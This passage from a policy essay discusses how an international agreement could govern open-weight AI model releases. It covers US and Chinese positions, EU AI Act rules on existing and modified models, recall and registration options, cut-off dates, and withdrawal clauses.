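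This example is a useful warning against relying on a single model's name or size, but it is weaker evidence that the older models were equally capable. The firms knew Mythos had already found flaws in the software they were examining, which made their search easier. The example also doesn't show that the same method would work in biology, where nobody can check thousands of guesses as cheaply as a computer can check software.

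R Street also argues that American restrictions send users to Chinese models. It says the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped Chinese developers and showed customers that Washington could switch off American AI. It proposes voluntary federal guidelines, investment in validation infrastructure, and more research on how open and closed approaches can support each other. This is a serious objection to rules that only one country adopts, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes China, because American and Chinese models would then face the same tests.

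### Where the United States and China stand

The American government still favours open weights. On 24 November 2026 a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for them. Officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation but have not restricted Chinese AI companies. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, and to give American developers of open models more computing power.

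China, whose companies publish many of the most capable open models, has proposed more formal controls. A draft dated 16 October would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26, and that the commerce ministry says the proposal does not target any country. The public could comment until 15 November.

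The draft treats the weights and source code of models over the thresholds as restricted technology. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export, but giving foreign customers access through an online service would not, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would be roughly right to control the transfer of weights and leave the service stage of a release largely unrestricted.

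China's draft export controls may stop very little in practice. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports for open-source development could get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. An exporter with an automatic licence only has to register. The government would learn who was publishing which models, but the published details do not include a safety test that a model must pass before release.

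However, Beijing could later stop granting licences automatically. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that China isn't cutting off its open models now but wants to show that it can. An authority that already has a register and the legal power to refuse licences could add a test much faster than one starting from nothing. On paper, China's draft would therefore go further on open models than the American review does.

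In September, the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). They had already agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

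At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Bessent did not mention any limit on publishing weights when he described the results. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

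Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has promoted open-source AI as a benefit for developing countries and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Neither position rules out testing a few very capable models, but both governments would have to explain to their companies and allies why they had accepted such tests.

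### Why one large non-participant can undo a release rule

If a country that made a tenth of the world's CFCs had stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty could still have prevented most of the damage. A release rule is much more fragile, because anyone in the world can download a model from the one country that allows its publication:

*level of ability open to everyone = highest level that any developer publishes*

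Suppose ten developers can build a model with a certain dangerous ability, and nine of them agree to wait 12 months before publishing. If the tenth publishes after four months, everyone has the ability from then on, including people in the nine developers' own countries. Özcan and colleagues warn that even without a treaty, one developer can publish a model that another has held back as too dangerous.

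A country's absence from an agreement on new releases matters only if its companies can train models near the frontier. A small state with few chips or specialists could stay out with little effect, although it might host files that others had to delete. The United States and China currently matter most. China is the obvious concern for American drafters because its companies lead in open weights, but the United States would be the non-participant if it kept exempting open models while China tested its own.

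Members would also face pressure to leave. Their developers would lose customers to the outsider's untested models, and their security services would still have to deal with attackers who had those models. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty largely because Russia had never joined. A release agreement should therefore take effect only once every country with a leading developer has accepted it.

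A shared danger is probably the best reason for both to join. China's commerce ministry justified its draft partly by citing the risk that non-state actors could obtain AI that writes malicious code. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Amodei is very wary of the Chinese government, but he believes testing would have to include China. He also thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it serves China's interests too.

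A narrow agreement on biology would also require the two countries to give up relatively little. Neither gains much commercially from publishing a model that can help make a pandemic virus, and filtering seems to be most effective in that field. Each could test the other's published weights without entering the other's laboratories. Cyberattack skills would be harder to include, since both governments want them for their own use and software companies need them for defence.

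MacCarthy suggests using access to the American market as leverage, by requiring every model to pass American safety tests before companies in the United States can use it. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. Customs officers can't stop a download, so the requirement would work mainly through hosts and business customers. But those customers matter to Chinese developers, who earn money when companies pay for their hosted services. MacCarthy argues that Washington gives up this leverage by exempting open models from review.

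The United States could also offer to relax some chip controls in exchange for tests and declarations. That might attract China more than anything else on offer. But Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI for military superiority and repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. The deal could increase that danger by supplying more chips, even as it reduced the danger from open releases. Negotiators could limit the added danger by allowing extra chips only in declared data centres that inspectors can visit, although they would still have to trust that nobody was using those chips for a secret military model.

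## Writing the rule for models already released

If the United States and China agreed to test new models, they would still need a clause on the models already published. The clause could exempt those models or require them to be registered, removed from hosting platforms, or deleted by identifiable holders. The two governments' talks so far offer little to copy, but there is more in domestic law, above all the European Union's AI Act.

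### How the EU treats existing models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the models pose a systemic risk.

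The EU AI Act covers models already released but gives their developers extra time to comply. Under *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this deadline.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. Under the guidelines, developers of existing models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if this can't be done for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be disproportionately hard. Developers must disclose and justify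 any such case in their copyright policy and training summary.

This transition is workable because most of the duties require the developer to act but don't require changes to the copies. A company can write documentation for a model that a million people have downloaded without contacting any of them. A treaty can use the same two-year delay for such duties, but no delay would make it possible to collect the copies.

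Article 111 treats other existing technology differently. Most of the Act does not apply to high-risk systems, such as those for remote biometric identification, that are on the market before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on sale before August 2026 got only four months to meet a rule on marking their output.

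The Act's outright bans also apply to old high-risk systems. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so businesses may not use a system of any age for this purpose. A treaty could likewise forbid a harmful use of an old model while leaving possession of the model legal.

### Old models that someone changes

A model's release date doesn't settle how to treat later versions. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, covers the simple cases. The original and modified versions both get the extra time to comply if both reached the market before 2 August 2025, and neither does if both came later.

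How the rule treats an old model modified after the date depends on who modifies it. The European Commission counts everything a developer builds on the same initial training run as one model, even after release. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission considers a change significant if it used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level.

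Treating later versions as the same model makes sense for continuing duties, because it prevents a developer from ending its duty to assess risks by renaming the model. But it also means a developer could keep improving a model from before August 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply. If a treaty used this definition and permanently exempted old models, the developer could keep publishing stronger versions under the exemption for as long as the original training run remained a useful base.

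### What recall could mean for open weights

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can hold talks with the developer first, and if the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, it can make that promise binding. The 2026 amendments did not change this power. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

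The Act defines recall only for AI systems, not for models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return, removal from service or disabling, and withdrawal as stopping further supply. The amended definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* still refer only to systems.

If the Commission applied the same definition to models, a developer could carry out a recall without recovering every copy, because the definition depends on the aim of a measure and not its result. The definition also covers systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist with the weights on a home computer would probably fall outside the recall.

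Article 93 also applies to providers, and when a developer uploads a model to someone else's site, the Commission regards the developer as the provider. A request under Article 93 would not by itself oblige the site to do anything. The developer would probably delete its own files, ask hosts to remove other copies, tell its known business customers to stop using the model and publish a warning. That is more than Microsoft did for WizardLM-2, but private copies would remain, as they did in that case.

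EU lawmakers seem to accept this limit. In explaining the ban on sexual images, the European Parliament and Council write that when people get around a system's safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. They name open-source releases as an example. For those, a safer version may be all the developer can offer.

For future releases, a treaty could require licences that oblige users to delete the weights when notified. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with this term probably wouldn't count as open-source, but developers of systemic-risk models can't use the open-source exemption anyway. The term would be hard to enforce against anonymous holders, and it wouldn't apply to older models that people already hold under permissive licences.

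### The four options

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Puts no holder in breach | Dangerous models stay legal to host and sell | Whether the model was public before the cut-off date |
| Register | Gives a baseline for judging later versions | Work for developers and testers | The file's hash and its test scores |
| Remove from hosts | Slows casual users | Legitimate users lose easy access | Whether known hosts still offer the model |
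| Require deletion | Ends open use by known organisations | Disarms the holders least likely to misuse it | Declared computers, but not hidden backups |

An exemption is the easiest option to implement and the only one that everyone can comply with immediately. It can be partial, with a treaty exempting people from any penalty for holding a model while still forbidding them to sell it as an attack tool. A complete exemption would be hard to justify for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because hosts could keep advertising it even after everyone knew the danger.

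Published weights are unusually easy to register. An authority can download an open-weight model, record its hash and test it even if the developer refuses to cooperate or has gone out of business. For a closed model, the authority needs the developer's help, so the EU gave the European Commission powers to request documents (*Article 91*) and to examine models through online access or source code (*Article 92*).

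Like the testing rule for new models, the register should cover only models above a set level of ability or computing power. It would not show how many copies exist. A public list of dangerous abilities could also help people choose a model to misuse, so the authority should publish the models' names and hashes but share the detailed results only with governments and the companies that need to prepare.

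Removing a model from hosting sites delays its misuse but also inconveniences researchers and businesses, so a treaty should reserve removal for models that fail a test for severe harm. Each removal order should include a review date, since software companies may fix the flaws in their products that made the model dangerous.

Requiring deletion is usually the worst choice for a public model. The holders that an authority can identify are mostly companies, universities and public bodies. Deleting their copies doesn't weaken an attacker who has kept one, and some of these holders may need the model for defence, as Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 after the break-in. Deletion makes sense when the authority has a complete list of holders, as with the outside testers of an unpublished model.

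### A hypothetical with three models

In a hypothetical case, an agreement sets a cut-off date of 1 January 2028. In October 2027 a developer publishes the weights of a capable model called Alder, which took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Five large hosts offer it, 300 organisations have told regulators they use it, and an unknown number of people have private copies.

In March 2028, a start-up trains Alder further on cyberattacks, using 10²² operations, and wants to publish the result as Alder-Sec. Alder's developer finished training a stronger successor, Alder 2, in November 2027, but nobody outside the company has the weights.

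If the agreement exempts existing models, all 300 organisations can keep using Alder. How the agreement treats Alder-Sec depends on its definition of a derivative. Under a test like the EU's, the start-up would take on a developer's duties only if it used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It used one two-thousandth of that, so it could publish an attack tool without approval.

Suppose instead that the authority has registered and tested Alder. Alder solved 40 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and Alder-Sec solves 65. The authority can show that the start-up has added a substantial ability, treat Alder-Sec as a new model and refuse to let it be published. If the authority had no score from before the dispute, the start-up could claim that Alder had always been able to solve 65 of the tasks.

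If the agreement requires hosts to remove Alder, the five hosts delete it and block new uploads. Someone looking for it in February 2028 has to find a torrent or a friend with a copy. The start-up already has the weights, so it can still make Alder-Sec but can't easily distribute it through the main sites.

Even if all 300 organisations complied with a deletion rule and inspectors confirmed it on their main servers, a ransomware gang that downloaded Alder in October would still have it and be just as capable. Hospitals and banks that used Alder to look for flaws in their own systems would lose it.

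For a model that is dangerous mainly because it helps with cyberattacks, registration combined with a limited exemption for holders works best. If Alder could also help someone make a pathogen, the authority should add an order for hosts to remove it. Few legitimate users need that ability, so they would lose less from the removal, and defenders would take years to catch up.

Alder 2 should come under the full rules whichever option the drafters choose for Alder, because its developer hasn't yet published the weights. The developer will probably argue that a model trained before the cut-off is existing stock. But publication is the irreversible step, so the agreement can still require a test before release and keep the weights private if the model fails. This would be true even if the developer had made Alder 2 by training Alder further, although the EU's guidelines would then count the two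 as the same model.

### A rush to publish before the cut-off date

A developer can release a model before a cut-off date by uploading one file, whereas a company stockpiling CFCs before a ban has to make and store the gas, and can use each tonne only once. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order against Anthropic, which shows how quickly a company can publish a model that is ready.

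How strongly developers are tempted to release a model before a cutoff depends on what they gain. Under the AI Act, a company that released a model on 1 August 2025 got two years to comply. A company that released one three days later had duties immediately, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. The first company therefore gained about one extra year without enforcement, and both ended up with the same duties. A permanent exemption from testing would be worth far more, especially to a developer that expected its model to fail.

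Advance notice also lets newer models into the exempt stock, so a drafter should set the date in the past, as the drafters of the chemical weapons exemptions did for buried and sea-dumped shells. The day governments announce the negotiations would be a natural choice. The clause could read:

> An existing model is one whose complete weights any member of the public could download before the day these negotiations were announced. A developer, host or government must register its hash within 60 days of the agreement taking effect.

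Without the public access requirement, a developer could record the hash of an unpublished model and claim years later that it belonged to the old stock, because a hash alone proves only that a file existed. Hosts' upload records could settle most disputes about dates, though an obscure website's records would be less trustworthy.

Developers may object that a past date makes the rule retroactive. The agreement can address this by not penalizing them for publishing a model when doing so was legal. They would only have to register the model, cooperate with tests and submit later versions for approval. If the model failed the tests, hosts would have to remove it.

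Backdating reduces the reward for rushing a release, but a developer that cares more about spreading its weights than about future duties can still publish during the talks. To prevent that, the governments of countries with leading developers would need to agree to a temporary halt to the most capable open releases before they negotiate the rest. They should also plan for models in training. The Commission asked developers of such models to contact it early about any difficulty in complying, and a treaty authority could use similar conversations to learn which models were about to be released.

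### New models presented as old ones

A test based only on computing is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning can add a narrow skill with very little computing. Three unconnected companies could also each add 30 per cent of the original computing in turn, nearly doubling the total without any of them passing the EU's one-third mark. When a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, the Commission doesn't count the computing that went into the older model.

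The agreement should therefore look at what the changed version can do and count all the training since the cut-off date:

> A changed version published after the cut-off date counts as a new model if it scores at least 10 points higher than the registered original on a test of dangerous skills, or if all further training since that date exceeds 5 per cent of the original's training.

The two numbers are illustrations, and negotiators would need trial tests to choose sensible ones. The comparison must be with the registered original, not the latest derivative. Otherwise five publishers could each add nine points in turn and raise the score by 45 without any of them exceeding the limit.

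Testers should also remove the original's safeguards before they score it. The thousands of abliterated versions would then usually score about the same as the original, so the authority could leave them in the old category. Compressed copies would normally belong there too. The authority could concentrate on the much smaller number of versions that someone has given a new ability.

A start-up may not be able to afford these tests, so the authority could run them itself for small companies. Some publishers will also lie about which model they started from, and the authority could treat any capable model without a credible origin as new. That would be hard on an honest hobbyist who has lost the records, but only if the model was capable enough to reach the testing threshold.

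### Duties that nobody can carry out

No government could check whether copies of a released model remain in its territory. Under a rule that each member "shall ensure that no copy remains in its territory", officials would get used to signing statements they knew to be unreliable. They might then treat the testing rules, which they can follow, just as casually.

This danger is real but easy to exaggerate. Nearly all the other members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed their stockpiles despite the long breaches by Greece and Ukraine. Those members could see that the duty was achievable because other countries had met it, whereas nobody could set such an example for erasing a public model.

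The remedy is to give each duty to someone identifiable, with a specific action, a deadline and evidence that an inspector can examine:

> Within 24 hours of notice, a host must delete the listed files, block identical uploads and report the accounts that published them.

A large host can do this, and an inspector can test whether it has. If another copy appears on a private disk, the host hasn't broken the rule. The agreement should also say that finding an old copy in a state doesn't prove that the state broke the agreement. Members would then have no reason to hide such finds from one another.

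Recall orders need equally modest wording. They should list the steps a developer must take, without guaranteeing that the model will disappear. The EU's definition is a better starting point than a strict duty to achieve a result, because it refers to what a measure aims to achieve.

### When a member leaves

A country that leaves the mine treaty has to rebuild its stockpile, but a government that leaves an AI agreement could let its developers publish a prohibited model the same day. The six months' notice required by the mine treaty would therefore be too short for defenders to prepare for all the models the agreement had kept from being released.

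A longer notice period of 18 months would help with cyberattacks, though less with biology. Some duties should also outlast membership:

> A model that failed a test while its developer's state was a member must remain unpublished for five years after that state withdraws.

A government that has decided to leave might ignore the clause, and the remaining members couldn't force it to comply. They could still list the model, have hosting companies in their countries refuse it, and limit the developer's business in their markets. The clause would also protect a developer that preferred to keep the weights private but faced pressure at home to release them.

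The agreement must also cover material that a departing member obtained through it. Testing laboratories may hold copies of failed models and detailed instructions for misusing them. The departing state should return or delete these before the notice period ends. Deletion is a realistic duty here because the authority can keep a complete list of the copies it hands out, which should ideally be stored on sealed machines. If members received extra chips for joining, the supply and servicing of those chips should stop at the same time.

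Better still, the agreement could remove one reason for leaving, which is that members' developers lose customers to an outsider's open models. It could let the authority quickly approve members' comparable models if tests show that they add no dangerous ability to what anyone can already download. The least careful outsider would then set the general level of openness. But once the outsider's weights are public, keeping an equally capable model private does little to protect anyone, and the authority could still hold back any model that adds dangerous abilities.
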